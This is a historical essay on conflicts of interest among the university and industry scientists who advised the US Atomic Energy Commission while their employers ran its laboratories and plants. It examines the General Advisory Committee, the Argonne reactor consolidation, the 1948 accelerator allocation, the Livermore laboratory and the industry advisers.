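# Conflicts of interest among scientists who both advised and contracted with the Atomic Energy Commission

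## Why the Commission's advisers were so often its contractors

The United States Atomic Energy Commission (AEC, or the Commission) was the civilian agency that ran, promoted and later regulated American atomic energy from 1947 to 1975. It owned the laboratories and factories that developed and made the country's nuclear weapons, but universities and companies operated almost all of them under contract. Many of the scientists and engineers who advised the Commission drew their salaries from those same universities and companies.

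Scientists came to both advise the Commission and contract with it because of how it chose to run its plants. For years the law exempted these advisers from parts of the conflict-of-interest statutes. In 1962 Congress created the "special government employee", a part-time official subject to lighter rules than full-time ones. Those rules now affect researchers at AI companies who advise the government.

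### What the Commission owned and who ran it

At midnight on 31 December 1946 the Commission took over the Manhattan Engineer District, the Army organisation that had built the atomic bomb. In its first report to Congress, the Atomic Energy Commission (1947) listed a 59,000-acre reservation at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, whose plants separated uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. It also listed nearly 400,000 acres at Hanford, Washington, where reactors made plutonium, and a weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Research centres near Chicago, at Berkeley and on Long Island were in operation or under construction. Making fissionable material took about 80 per cent of operating spending by the end of 1947.

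Few of the people at these sites worked for the government. The Manhattan District had more than 5,000 direct employees when the Commission took it over, and its contractors had more than 50,000. The proportions were much the same a year later, when the Atomic Energy Commission's *Third Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1948) counted about 500 Commission employees in Washington, 4,800 in the field, and about 55,000 people on contractors' payrolls at Commission sites. The Commission's *Second Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1947) stated that the agency ran none of its major production or research programmes directly.

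The table sets the operators at the handover beside those that the Atomic Energy Commission (1951) listed four years later.

| Site | Main work | Operator, start of 1947 | Operator, end of 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Weapons research and design | University of California | University of California |
| Radiation Laboratory, Berkeley | Nuclear physics | University of California | University of California |
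| Argonne, near Chicago | Reactor research | University of Chicago | University of Chicago |
| Brookhaven, Long Island | General atomic research | Associated Universities, Inc. (site under construction) | Associated Universities, Inc. |
| Oak Ridge laboratory, Tennessee | General research, radioisotopes | Monsanto Chemical | Union Carbide & Carbon |
| Oak Ridge uranium plants | Uranium-235 | Tennessee Eastman; Carbide & Carbon Chemicals | Union Carbide & Carbon |
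| Hanford, Washington | Plutonium | General Electric | General Electric |
| Sandia, Albuquerque | Ordnance engineering and weapon assembly | University of California, as part of Los Alamos | Sandia Corporation (Western Electric) |

Nine eastern universities set up Associated Universities, a non-profit corporation, to run Brookhaven. They were Columbia, Cornell, Harvard, Johns Hopkins, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Pennsylvania, Princeton, Rochester and Yale. Sandia began in 1945 as Z Division, the ordnance arm of Los Alamos, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *History*. The University of California therefore managed it, as Furman (1988) also notes in *Sandia National Laboratories*. When Sandia outgrew Los Alamos, President Truman asked the telephone company AT&T to take charge. AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, did so on 1 November 1949 for no profit and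 no fee, according to the corporate historian at Sandia National Laboratories.

### Why the Commission kept the contractors, and how it paid them

The 1946 Atomic Energy Act allowed but did not require the Commission to hire outside operators. In 1951 the Commission described its choice to keep using them as probably its most important administrative decision. The first reason it gave was continuity. The plants were running well in 1947, and switching to government crews might have slowed or stopped the production of bomb material. The Commission later considered running new projects itself on several occasions, but each time concluded that an experienced firm would do the work faster and better. The policy also had a political purpose. The Senate committee that drafted the Act had wanted to reconcile a government monopoly with private enterprise, and contracts gave industry a foothold for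 when the monopoly ended. This is the agency's own defence of its policy, but its worry about interrupted production is credible because most of the people who knew how to run the plants already worked for the contractors.

Nobody could quote a fixed price for a reactor of a kind that did not yet exist, or for a year of weapons research, so the Commission used cost-reimbursement contracts for its big laboratories and plants. Under these it paid what the work cost, sometimes with an agreed fee on top. The two sides settled a programme and a budget. The Commission then usually advanced the money into a special bank account, the contractor spent it on wages, materials and subcontracts, and government auditors checked the books. The Commission's rules barred fees set as a percentage of costs, which would have rewarded overspending. The government bore the special risks of the work. For accounting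 purposes, the Commission treated its major contractors as its branch offices.

University operators benefited from their contracts even though they generally took no fee, which can make them look disinterested. A contract gave a campus a large government-funded laboratory, with posts for its scientists and instruments that few universities could afford. In 1947 the Commission began to guarantee three years' salary for key scientists under certain research contracts, expressly to help contractors attract and keep good people. It also supported research in universities' own laboratories and paid as much as 90 per cent of the cost of some particle accelerators.

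Under these contracts, the Commission paid for judgement as well as labour. An operating contractor worked out with the local Commission office what each unit of a plant could produce and what that would cost. When the Commission planned a new plant, the operator of the existing ones might write the design criteria. In this sense, a contractor was already advising the Commission before any of its staff sat on a committee.

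### The advisory committees

The General Advisory Committee (GAC), the senior advisory body, consisted of nine civilians whom the President appointed under the 1946 Act to advise the Commission on scientific and technical matters. The Commission created the other committees most relevant here. The Advisory Committee on Biology and Medicine, created in September 1947, reviewed medical and biological research and health policy. A raw materials committee, set up the next month and headed by the president of the Homestake Mining Company, advised on finding and buying uranium ore. The Reactor Safeguard Committee examined the hazards of proposed reactors by checking contractors' safety studies. It was a forerunner of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which Congress made statutory in 1957.

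At the end of 1947, five of the GAC's nine members worked for universities that operated a Commission laboratory or shared in operating one. Enrico Fermi and Cyril Smith held posts at the University of Chicago, which ran Argonne. Glenn Seaborg was a professor at the University of California, which ran Los Alamos and the Radiation Laboratory. James Conant was president of Harvard and I. I. Rabi chaired the physics department at Columbia, two of the nine universities that shared in operating Brookhaven. A sixth member, Hood Worthington, came from du Pont, which had built and run Hanford during the war and would sign on again in 1950 to build and operate the Savannah River plant in South Carolina. The chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed Los Alamos during the war but now headed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which does not appear on the list of laboratory operators.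 At the end of 1950, after several changes of membership, five members again worked for universities with such a tie.

The pattern extended to committees on administrative subjects. In 1947 the Commission appointed a temporary board to review its dealings with contractors, particularly in research. An MIT professor led the board and another sat on it, while MIT held a Commission research contract and belonged to the Brookhaven group. A Committee on Scientific Personnel, whose recommendations covered salaries, tenure and the use of consultants, included the University of Chicago's business manager and the chairman of Argonne's board of governors. The people who best understood the contracts were parties to them. These ties are not evidence that anyone shaped their advice to suit an employer.

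### A small pool of experts

For nuclear weapons and reactors in 1947, the Commission could hardly have found advisers without such ties. Nearly everyone with practical experience had gained it in the wartime project, and the knowledge was secret. The Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, was a lawyer who told the Senate that he had no technical background worth mentioning. Robert Bacher, the only physicist among the five Commissioners, took the job because he feared that otherwise no scientist would get a seat. Hewlett and Duncan (1969) point out in *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history, that every member of the first GAC had taken part in the wartime programme, while most of the Commissioners and their staff had not. Seaborg's team had discovered plutonium, Smith had played a key part in fabricating the weapons, and Worthington had helped to build Hanford. The new agency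 relied on them heavily while it learned its work. The shortage was even worse in medicine, where the Commission complained in 1947 that too few physicians and biophysicists were competent in the nuclear field at all.

Secrecy then made it hard for outsiders to gain the same expertise. A chemist outside the programme could not learn about plutonium from the journals. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had to investigate a person's character, associations and loyalty before that person could see secret information, which the Act called "restricted data". People whom the Army had cleared during the war could keep their access while the FBI investigated them, which gave them a head start. Companies without contracts were also at a disadvantage. The Atomic Energy Commission conceded that its contractors were gaining technical knowledge "obtainable in no other way" and that this favoured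 some firms over others. It tried to spread the work and release what information it safely could.

The argument from scarcity has limits, because the Commission could bring in outsiders when it wanted them. In October 1947 it appointed an Industrial Advisory Group of executives from power, oil and manufacturing companies, cleared them for the secrets they needed, and within three months had taken them round every major site with possible industrial uses. The loyalty checks also turned few people away. Of about 200,000 people whom the FBI investigated up to the end of 1950, some 1,600, or under one per cent, either left before a decision or failed to get clearance, though this figure covers the whole workforce and leaves out scientists who never applied. In 1947 an outsider could be cleared in months but would have needed years to gain experience with chain reactions. The case for accepting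 conflicted advisers was therefore strong on bomb design and reactor hazards, but much weaker on salaries, contract terms or mining, where competent people without a Commission contract must have existed.

### Four kinds of stake

A conflict of interest is a situation in which an official's private tie could sway, or seem to sway, official advice or decisions. The term carries no implication that it did. The five Commissioners served full time, and the Act required them to give up every other business or employment. Their part-time advisers kept their jobs, and with them one or more of four quite different stakes. (The Commission had a conflict of its own, which is a separate matter: it was charged both with promoting atomic energy and with regulating it.)

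The simplest conflict of interest came from an adviser's salary. Edward Teller chaired the Reactor Safeguard Committee in 1950 while he was an assistant director of Los Alamos, a laboratory that depended on the Commission's funding. A Chicago professor's salary depended less on the Commission, since the university would presumably have kept paying its physicists if Argonne had lost a programme.

An adviser had a stake in his employer's contracts even if his own salary was safe. This is called an institutional interest, meaning a concern for the money, programme or standing of the place where he worked. Conant stood to gain nothing personally if Brookhaven prospered, but he was president of a university that helped run it. Most of the overlap between advising and contracting on the GAC was of this kind.

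Private holdings or claims are those an adviser has personally, such as shares in a company that sold ore or equipment to the Commission, or a claim over an invention. The 1946 Act barred patent rights over inventions to the extent that they were used to make fissionable material or atomic weapons, but it let the Commission pay awards to the inventors. A Patent Compensation Board began hearing such cases in 1949 and had received ten by the end of 1950. An adviser could therefore have a claim against the agency he advised. The Commission's published committee lists gave members' employers but not their investments, so an outsider could not have spotted such a stake from them.

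A scientist can be committed to his own line of research without having a financial interest in it. Suppose the Commission asks a physicist who has spent fifteen years on particle accelerators whether it should pay for a larger one. He will probably be in favour, and he may well be right. His enthusiasm and his competence both come from those fifteen years, so disclosing his interests or selling shares would not separate them.

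## How laboratory and university scientists advised on their own institutions' work

The General Advisory Committee first met on 3 January 1947, in the Commission's first week. According to Hewlett and Duncan, Glenn Seaborg, a chemist at the University of California's Radiation Laboratory, spoke that afternoon about practical difficulties he had met in running laboratory work. He mainly wanted the Commission to declassify technical data promptly and to exempt some laboratory employees from security clearance. These requests were reasonable and drew on firsthand experience, and they would also have made work easier at laboratories like his own. Much of the committee's later advice likewise drew on members' direct knowledge and stood to benefit institutions like theirs.

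### How the committee reached its advice

Committee members served staggered terms, which eventually became six years long. The President appointed them, but the Commission influenced the choice. It recommended Oppenheimer, and it decided to fill the committee with physical scientists and engineers and leave biology and medicine to a separate body. The members elected their own chairman at the first meeting of each year. The 1946 Act required them to meet at least four times a year but otherwise let them set their own procedures.

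In 1952, shortly before three of the original members finished their terms, the committee's nine members published an account of how they worked. The committee had held 30 scheduled meetings in five and a half years, each lasting two or three days, and members had rarely missed one.

The members took most of their agenda from the Commission. In the first year or two they often raised their own questions, but later they asked the Commissioners what decisions the Commission faced and worked from the answer. They thought this had perhaps led them to put off some technical problems for too long.

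They relied on the Commission for information too. If they wanted to question a contractor, a laboratory director or a consultant, they asked the Commission to arrange it. Inevitably they heard things from friends in the laboratories, but they wrote that they had neither depended on such "random sources" nor cultivated them. They did claim first-hand knowledge of Los Alamos, where at least six of the original nine had been closely involved during the war, and of the programme's support for basic physical science and the training of scientists. Their employers' interests and their own past work gave them obvious stakes in both.

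After reading the papers and hearing oral reports, the members usually discussed the harder questions with the Commissioners. Their chairman then wrote to the Commission's chairman with the facts, opinions and advice they were ready to give. Most of these letters were highly classified. The members sought unanimity on almost every important point and, with very few exceptions, reached it. They also gave the Commission their minutes and asked it not to pass them on.

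The members of the General Advisory Committee considered hiring a staff but always decided against it, because they thought part-time scientists should not set themselves up as an autonomous agency. Their only regular help was a part-time secretary, who arranged the meetings and recorded the discussion. The first secretary, John Manley, was associate director of Los Alamos, and the second, Richard Dodson, chaired the chemistry department at Brookhaven.

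Each of these choices had a decent reason, but together they did little to prevent self-interested advice. A reader of a unanimous letter could not tell which member had argued hardest for it. Without a staff, the committee had nobody independent of both the laboratories and the Commission to check the papers it received. The Commissioners were better placed than most readers, since they knew where the members worked, heard many of the arguments in person and could consult the minutes. A physicist at a university with no contract could do none of this. The 1952 account also contains no rule for a member whose employer stood to gain from a decision.

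### The members and their employers

The table covers the nine members at the end of 1947 and the nine who signed the 1952 account, with four people in both groups. It lists contracts to run laboratories and plants, but not smaller research contracts or members' patent claims.

| Member | Year | Employer | Employer's operating contracts | Member's own laboratory role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Conant | 1947, 1952 | Harvard (president) | Shared in Brookhaven | None known |
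| Lee DuBridge | 1947, 1952 | California Institute of Technology (president) | None | Board of Brookhaven's operator |
| J. Robert Oppenheimer | 1947, 1952 | Institute for Advanced Study (director) | None | Wartime director of Los Alamos |
| I. I. Rabi | 1947, 1952 | Columbia | Shared in Brookhaven | Board of Brookhaven's operator |
| Enrico Fermi | 1947 | University of Chicago | Argonne | Wartime work on reactors and at Los Alamos |
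| Hartley Rowe | 1947 | United Fruit Company | None | Wartime consultant at Los Alamos |
| Glenn Seaborg | 1947 | University of California | Los Alamos, Radiation Laboratory | Research at the Radiation Laboratory |
| Cyril Smith | 1947 | University of Chicago | Argonne | Wartime metallurgist at Los Alamos |
| Hood Worthington | 1947 | du Pont | Hanford until 1946; Savannah River from 1950 | Helped to build Hanford |
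| Oliver Buckley | 1952 | Bell Telephone Laboratories | Sandia, through a sister company | None known |
| Willard Libby | 1952 | University of Chicago | Argonne | None known |
| Eger Murphree | 1952 | Standard Oil Development Company | None | None known |
| John von Neumann | 1952 | Institute for Advanced Study | None | Consultant at Los Alamos |
| Walter Whitman | 1952 | MIT | Shared in Brookhaven | None known |

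According to *Research*, the chapter of *Atomic Shield* on laboratories and universities, DuBridge and Rabi both served on the board of Associated Universities, which operated Brookhaven. DuBridge therefore had a closer tie to Brookhaven than his university job alone would have given him, since his university did not belong to the group. By 1952 the University of California no longer had anyone on the committee, but four members still worked for universities that ran Argonne or helped run Brookhaven. Buckley was connected to Sandia through AT&T, which owned both Bell Laboratories and Sandia's operator, Western Electric.

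Some members also advised the armed services, the Commission's main customer. From January 1947, Conant chaired the atomic energy committee of the Joint Research and Development Board, and Oppenheimer was a member. The board coordinated research for the armed services. This was a conflict of roles, though neither man's employer gained from it.

In the mid-1950s the overlap became more direct. The Berkeley physicist Edwin McMillan served on the General Advisory Committee from 1954 to 1958, and Edward Teller served from 1956 to 1958. Both were associate directors of the University of California's Radiation Laboratory, McMillan at Berkeley and Teller at its weapons branch in Livermore. For about two years, senior managers of one contractor's laboratory therefore held two of the committee's nine seats. Each man became director of his laboratory only in 1958, as his time on the committee was ending,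 but their lower rank before then hardly matters for a conflict of interest.

### Moving reactor work to Argonne, 1947–48

In March 1947 the committee faced its first big question about where work should be done. Carroll Wilson, the Commission's general manager, proposed concentrating urgent projects in the Commission's own facilities and separating them from general research. Reactor projects were then scattered over several sites. Argonne, under the University of Chicago, was designing a fast breeder, a reactor meant to make more fuel than it burned. The Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge, run by Monsanto, had designs for a "high-flux" reactor, which would produce an intense stream of neutrons for testing materials, and a gas-cooled reactor to generate power. General Electric had another project at Schenectady, New York.

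Fermi and Smith worked for the university that ran Argonne. Much of the committee's information also came from people with a stake. Walter Zinn, Argonne's director and a former student of Fermi's, wrote the reactor section of the research report that the committee received in February. Manley, the committee's secretary, visited Clinton and sent Oppenheimer a discouraging account of its organisation and morale. In a subcommittee paper in March, Smith recommended concentrating on the fast breeder and the high-flux reactor and giving only limited study to the other two designs.

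The committee's members liked the idea of one central laboratory, preferably on Argonne's new land in Du Page County, outside Chicago. Oppenheimer told the Commissioners that there were too few reactor scientists to spread across isolated laboratories, especially when security rules hampered communication between them. He added that most members thought Clinton would "not live even if it is built up". But the committee would not press for even a partial merger if the scientists strongly opposed it.

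Fermi, whose university stood to gain, was among the more hesitant. He doubted that the Commission could simply order the high-flux team to move from Oak Ridge to Argonne, and he asked whether it should first establish firm direction from Washington. He accepted Wilson's general proposal but was reluctant to add a recommendation for a central laboratory.

The committee strongly influenced the Commission's decisions. On 8 April the Commission's research director, James Fisk, presented a plan he and Wilson had made to build the high-flux reactor at Clinton after all. Conant strongly opposed it, and Oppenheimer agreed with him. Within two days the Commission had decided against building the reactor there, though it did not set up a central laboratory either. In their account of Fisk's disappointment, Hewlett and Duncan ask whether it was good for advisers to overturn responsible officials' plans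 by prestige alone.

A dispute over contractors settled the matter at the end of the year. The Commission had chosen the University of Chicago to replace Monsanto, which was leaving Clinton, but Chicago could not find a permanent director. Six candidates had turned the job down by December. Union Carbide, which ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, was willing to take over the laboratory because it hoped to end its trouble with rival trade unions there. On 26 December three Commissioners met at David Lilienthal's house and approved the transfer to Carbide. Reactor development, including the high-flux project, went to Argonne. Robert Bacher, one of the three, reported that the GAC still favoured a central laboratory. Failing that, it preferred to divide reactor work between Argonne and Brookhaven rather than between Argonne and Clinton.

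Both of the committee's preferences thus favoured laboratories run by its members' employers over one run by Monsanto, which had nobody on the committee. Other details fit self-interest less well. Conant and Oppenheimer, neither of whom worked for Chicago, did the most among the advisers to keep the high-flux reactor away from Clinton in April. Fermi, who did work for Chicago, held back. Wilson and his staff made the final decision under pressure from an expiring contract, and Chicago lost the Oak Ridge job as a result. Argonne stood to gain, but Zinn worried about taking on so much at once, and some of the midwestern universities that shared its facilities feared that reactor development would crowd out basic research. The centralisation plan collapsed in the summer of 1948, and by the spring of 1949 Oak Ridge again had a strong programme in reactor technology.

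In February 1947, when there was talk at Oak Ridge of merging Clinton with Brookhaven, some scientists on the staff voiced fears that strong figures in the Brookhaven group, such as Rabi, would dominate the merged laboratory. Hewlett and Duncan do not report that anyone accused Rabi of slanting his advice.

### Accelerators for Berkeley and Brookhaven, 1948

Two members' loyalties conflicted over particle accelerators, which drive particles into atomic nuclei at high speed. In October 1947 Fisk got the Commissioners to set aside $15 million for large ones. Berkeley and Brookhaven both wanted a proton synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator that would give protons energies of billions of electron volts. Berkeley's engineers had designed a machine of 10 billion electron volts, and Brookhaven was planning one of 2.5 billion.

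Rabi had already played a part in Brookhaven's plans. He visited Berkeley as a member of the GAC and returned to Brookhaven enthusiastic about the synchrotron. The physicist in charge of accelerators at Brookhaven had at first been sure that the laboratory needed a different type of machine, but his colleagues grew more interested in the synchrotron as they learned of the studies at Berkeley and in England. There is no sign that Berkeley objected to Rabi's visit, although it gave Brookhaven an official adviser's impressions of a competitor's work.

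The Commission asked the GAC to referee in February 1948. Most members thought one machine in the lower range would probably be enough, but they could not agree on which to build or where. According to *Research*, Rabi and Seaborg "demonstrated their respective loyalties to Brookhaven and Berkeley", while the others seemed undecided. Fermi wanted only one machine but worried about morale at the laboratory that lost. The committee eventually recommended two machines of substantially different energies and left the two laboratories to settle the details with Fisk.

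Brookhaven and Berkeley agreed on which machine each would build at a meeting in Berkeley on 8 March. Both could see that the smaller machine would probably be finished first but might leave its laboratory unable to compete at higher energies. Brookhaven agreed to build for 2.5 to 3 billion electron volts after Fisk told its director that he knew of no rule limiting a laboratory to one machine. Berkeley took the 6 to 7 billion range, enough to create fundamental particles in pairs. The Commission approved the arrangement on 14 April.

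This is the clearest documented case of members backing their own institutions. The whole committee knew which proposals Rabi and Seaborg favored, so neither could present his preference as neutral, and each was well placed to find weaknesses in the other's case. Most members had thought one lower-energy machine was enough, but the committee ended up giving each laboratory a machine instead of choosing between the proposals. The wish to avoid turning either laboratory down probably raised the cost, though the members also had a scientific reason for wanting two energies. Both machines proved valuable, and in 1955 physicists at Berkeley used theirs to produce the first antiprotons, but we cannot tell from that success whether a disinterested committee would have paid for both in 1948.

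### More money for the universities

Nearly all the GAC's academic members had a stake in the general level of research funding. In October 1947 the committee urged the Commission to support basic research beyond its own laboratories, "especially in the universities and other research establishments". It suggested spending between $10 million and $30 million, most of it in private institutions. Congress had not managed to create a National Science Foundation, and the members argued that further delay would harm American science.

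Fisk resisted, wanting to limit the Commission's support largely to work that used materials, facilities or information that only the Commission had. His deputy thought this rule would help protect public money from "the enthusiastic raids of ambitious scientists". After Fisk resigned in 1948, his successor took the committee's side, and in March 1949 the Commission approved direct research contracts with universities. The new director had proposed $10 million a year for the physical sciences, the least the committee had recommended.

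The advice plainly suited the people who gave it, but scientists outside the committee were asking for much the same. In April 1948 Louis Ridenour, dean of the graduate school at the University of Illinois, sent Lilienthal a furious letter about the Commission's failure to lead in research. He complained in particular that it was reluctant to support basic research outside a few of the largest universities. Ridenour agreed with the GAC that the Commission should spend more, but he objected to a pattern of spending that benefited the employers of several committee members.

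The new procedure partly separated advice from awards. The Commission's headquarters would choose among individual proposals, and a field office would then negotiate and administer each contract. GAC members could argue for more total funding without deciding which professors received it.

### The second weapons laboratory, 1951–52

In 1951 Teller campaigned for a second laboratory to design nuclear weapons because he believed that Los Alamos was not pursuing the hydrogen bomb hard enough. The GAC, with the exception of Libby, advised against it, but this time the committee was overruled. The majority feared that a rival laboratory would draw scarce people away from Los Alamos and slow work on the bomb.

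None of the nine worked for the University of California, which ran Los Alamos, so no member was protecting an employer's contract. Several had other ties to Los Alamos. Oppenheimer had built the laboratory, von Neumann consulted for it, and in 1947 the committee had made its revival the Commission's first priority. These ties might have led members to overrate the laboratory and underrate a competitor, but members were also well qualified to judge how many good weapons designers the country had. There is not enough evidence to separate the influence of their attachment from that of their expertise.

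The new laboratory's promoters had a more concrete stake. Ernest Lawrence, founder and director of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, proposed to put it at Livermore, where some of his staff were already building a giant accelerator to make plutonium. Others had used the site to prepare measurements for a 1951 weapons test. If the Commission agreed, Lawrence would gain a large new branch, and Teller would gain a laboratory committed to the work he wanted done.

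When Teller failed to persuade the Commission, he took his case to the Defense Department and to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the Commission for Congress. By late March 1952 he had won so many allies that the Commission concluded it would have to build the laboratory. Lawrence's reputation and his record with large projects allayed most of its remaining doubts. Livermore existed by September, and the University of California then ran both of the country's nuclear weapons design laboratories.

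Rules that covered only the GAC would not have addressed this conflict of interest. Teller and Lawrence worked for contractors and did not sit on the committee, but they reached the decision-makers and prevailed over the official advisers. Two years later the GAC reviewed Livermore's work after a series of tests in the Pacific, heard Teller's diagnosis of one of the shots, and praised the laboratory staff's ability. By 1956 Teller was a member of the committee.

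### Recusal, and advice against interest

Hewlett and Duncan do not mention any member staying out of the Argonne or accelerator discussions because of a conflict of interest. Members had little legal reason to step aside, because the law exempted them from parts of the conflict-of-interest statutes.

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Minutes, Thirty-fourth Meeting of the General Advisory Committee* (1953) record that the members met in Washington on 23 March with Rabi in the chair. He reported that $5 million had been restored to the budget for accelerators and said he thought it was too little. He also reviewed the case of Nicholas Christofilos, who had found a better way to focus particle beams before American physicists did. The members thought Christofilos would be valuable at any of several laboratories and that Brookhaven should try to hire him promptly. Later that morning, Rabi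 asked the Commission's chairman about its policy on contracts with universities.

Rabi left the room twice that day, for half an hour during a discussion of nuclear power and for five minutes during a session on materials for weapons. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's minute-taker gave no reason for either absence, and neither subject was a particular concern of Columbia or Brookhaven. Rabi was present for the discussions of accelerators and of Brookhaven's hiring. The minute-taker noted no recusals through the first day and into the second afternoon. This was one meeting of a great many, but the members apparently saw nothing odd in a chairman taking the lead on matters that affected his own laboratory.

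The same minutes show that the committee did not always hide its disagreements. The members split over whether the government should promise to buy plutonium from privately owned reactors, with Wigner and von Neumann in favour of a commitment, and they agreed to tell the Commission about the split. (Eugene Wigner, formerly co-director of Clinton, had joined the committee by then. So had Fisk, the research director whose plan it had helped to defeat in 1947.)

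Members also gave advice that did their institutions no obvious good. Fermi's doubts about moving people to Argonne are one example, and the committee's statement on nuclear power is a better one. In 1947 many people expected cheap atomic electricity, and scientists who wanted money for reactors had an incentive to encourage that expectation. Instead, the GAC wrote in November that it did not see how, even under the most favourable circumstances, nuclear fuel could replace any considerable part of the world's power supply within twenty years. Fermi and Smith had already revised a gloomier draft, hoping to make it sound somewhat more optimistic.

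The reliability of these accounts depends on who wrote them. Hewlett and Duncan were historians on the Commission's staff, and Seaborg was its chairman the whole time they were preparing the book. They reported having full access to the Commission's files and said it required no changes except to protect classified information. Their remark about Seaborg's loyalty to Berkeley suggests that they did not write to please him.

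The political scientist Richard Sylves later wrote a history of the GAC, mainly from its declassified records. He detailed the members' appointments and careers, including how their career paths were associated. Such evidence can show how closely the advisers were connected, but not that a connection changed a vote. A reviewer praised the study as careful but complained that it offered few criticisms of the committee or its members and said little about the politics around them. The reviewer also noted that Anthony Tomei, the committee's secretary for almost its entire existence, had closely reviewed every version of the manuscript. Sylves acknowledged that he and Tomei essentially agreed on how to interpret the events, and he took sole responsibility for any critical remarks.

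### The medical committees

In biology and medicine the conflict of interest was plainer, and the Commission corrected part of it within months. On 23 January 1947 an interim committee that the Commission had inherited from the Army met in Washington to review existing medical projects and recommend a budget. Hewlett and Duncan describe its ordinary members, without naming them, as the leaders of the biomedical projects at the major laboratories and private institutions. The chairman was Stafford Warren, who had run the wartime medical programme as an Army colonel.

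The interim committee found the wartime research impressive and asked for much more of it. It recommended $5.9 million for fiscal year 1948, divided among fifteen Commission laboratories and private institutions. About half would go to Argonne and the University of Rochester. The other national laboratories would receive roughly $500,000 each and the other private universities about $100,000 each.

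The people who ran the programmes had therefore recommended their own programmes' funding. The group's recommendation is documented, but not what each member asked for his own project. There was a respectable case for the spending, because workers were handling substances whose effects on the body nobody yet understood. Warren wanted research on how radioactive materials entered the body, how toxic they were and what damage they did. Hardly anyone outside the existing projects knew the subject, but a committee of project leaders was a poor judge of whether their projects were the best use of the money.

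To turn the request into a policy he could defend, Wilson sought help in March from Frank Jewett, president of the National Academy of Sciences. This led to a medical board of review, with seven specialists under Robert Loeb. The board called for liberal support of research on radiation hazards in the Commission's own installations, some unclassified studies elsewhere, and more training. It also proposed a permanent advisory committee and a full-time medical director, to give the Commission medical expertise on its own staff.

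The permanent Advisory Committee on Biology and Medicine first met on 12 September 1947. Its chairman, Alan Gregg, came from the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity. The interim committee had consisted of the heads of the existing projects, but the Commission had taken time to balance the permanent committee's seven members by specialty and region. This change in membership weakened the direct link between recommending money and spending it.

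The new arrangement still relied on a small group of people. Loeb's board, which had designed it, also proposed the candidates for the permanent advisory committee, and four of the seven members chosen had sat on the board. The committee then recommended five people for the post of director. The Commission picked Shields Warren, a Harvard pathologist who had also served on the board, as the first director. He did not want the job and accepted it only until the Commission could find someone permanent. In a field with so few qualified people, the Commission may have been unable to avoid this overlap.

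The fellowship programme shows one way to avoid this conflict. The interim committee had called for extensive training in the medical uses of atomic energy, which was likely to benefit universities and laboratories like its members' own. Loeb's board endorsed the idea but recommended that the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, award the fellowships and the Commission only pay for them. Shields Warren announced the medical part of the programme in January 1948, with about $1 million for 180 fellowships in the first year.

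## How industry consultants and patent holders stood to gain

The professors on the General Advisory Committee mostly had a stake in their universities' money and standing. An executive who advised the Commission could learn things that would help his company profit, and an inventor who advised it could ask it to pay him personally. Both opportunities came from the government's monopoly on atomic technology and patents.

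### What an executive could learn

An executive with a security clearance could visit plants that his competitors could not enter. Although he could not publish what he saw or pass secret papers to engineers who lacked clearance, he could learn which processes worked, what the Commission would soon need to buy, and which of its problems his own firm might solve for a fee.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did little to stop an industry consultant from using secret data to benefit his company. Its harshest penalties for passing on such data applied to people who meant to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or who had reason to expect that result. It set no comparable penalty for using a secret to make better business decisions, and government-wide rules on advisers' use of inside information came only in 1962.

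### The Industrial Advisory Group, 1947–48

The Commission set up its Industrial Advisory Group to seek ways to win private industry's support, according to Physics Today's *AEC News* (1949). The chairman, James W. Parker, was president of the electric company Detroit Edison. Another member, Isaac Harter, was a director of the boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox.

Neither Parker's nor Harter's company was among the major contractors that Time magazine listed when the group reported. General Electric and Carbide & Carbon Chemicals held almost half the dollar value of the Commission's contracts with large companies. Dow Chemical, Monsanto, Westinghouse and the engineering firm Kellex shared the rest. Parker and Harter therefore had more reason to open the field to newcomers than to protect existing contracts.

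The group's report, issued by the Atomic Energy Commission (1948), is dated 15 December 1948. According to Time, its main finding was that industry could not help until the Commission gave it much more information. The members thought much of the secrecy was unnecessary and some of it harmed the programme. Businessmen often did not know where to ask for basic information.

The executives also complained that contracts were vague and that the Commission's scientists wanted to supervise everything. They proposed that the Commission set the objective and let companies choose how to reach it. Time's example was a reactor for ship propulsion at Argonne, which had repeatedly fallen behind while contractors and the Commission argued about how to do the job. Each group thought the work should go to people like themselves. The academic scientists on the General Advisory Committee had wanted a central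 laboratory for reactors, whereas the executives wanted to give practical engineers a freer hand.

One member of the Commission's staff told Time that the report showed industry was "drooling" to get hold of atomic processes, but this was unfair to at least part of the report. The group conceded that commercial opportunities in atomic energy were limited compared with those in other fields, an unlikely admission if it was trying to promote a new business. Its advice on secrecy would also have helped companies not represented in the group and weakened the advantage of General Electric and Carbide, which already had the information. The proposal to loosen supervision was more self-serving, since any company that later took a contract would benefit from it.

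### What two members' companies gained

Harter's case is the clearest example of a commercial benefit. An atomic process gave him an idea that helped Babcock & Wilcox refine its method of casting steel continuously, and a competitor without access could not have got the idea in the same way. Nobody seems to have thought this improper. Time reported it as an example of what other industries might gain if more engineers saw the Commission's technical problems.

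Detroit Edison's gain is harder to measure. In 1951 the Commission was negotiating with four groups of companies that wanted to study whether industry could develop and run reactors to produce power and fissionable material. Physics Today's *AEC News* (1951) reported that the team of Detroit Edison and Dow was one of the first two to sign an agreement. The Commission then put off all further proposals because its technical staff, laboratories and contractors were too busy, which gave companies that had moved quickly a head start.

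A year later the Commission accepted the Dow and Detroit Edison team's offer to begin a $250,000 programme of further studies and development work, according to Physics Today's *Industrial Atomic Power* (1952). Parker's time on the advisory group may have helped his company see the opportunity early, but the sequence of events does not show that the company needed inside knowledge to win its place. The four groups had answered an invitation from the Commission, and one of the others included Commonwealth Edison of Chicago. The Detroit team was also offering to launch a programme, with private financing of reactors as the eventual aim, and was not collecting a fee for advice.

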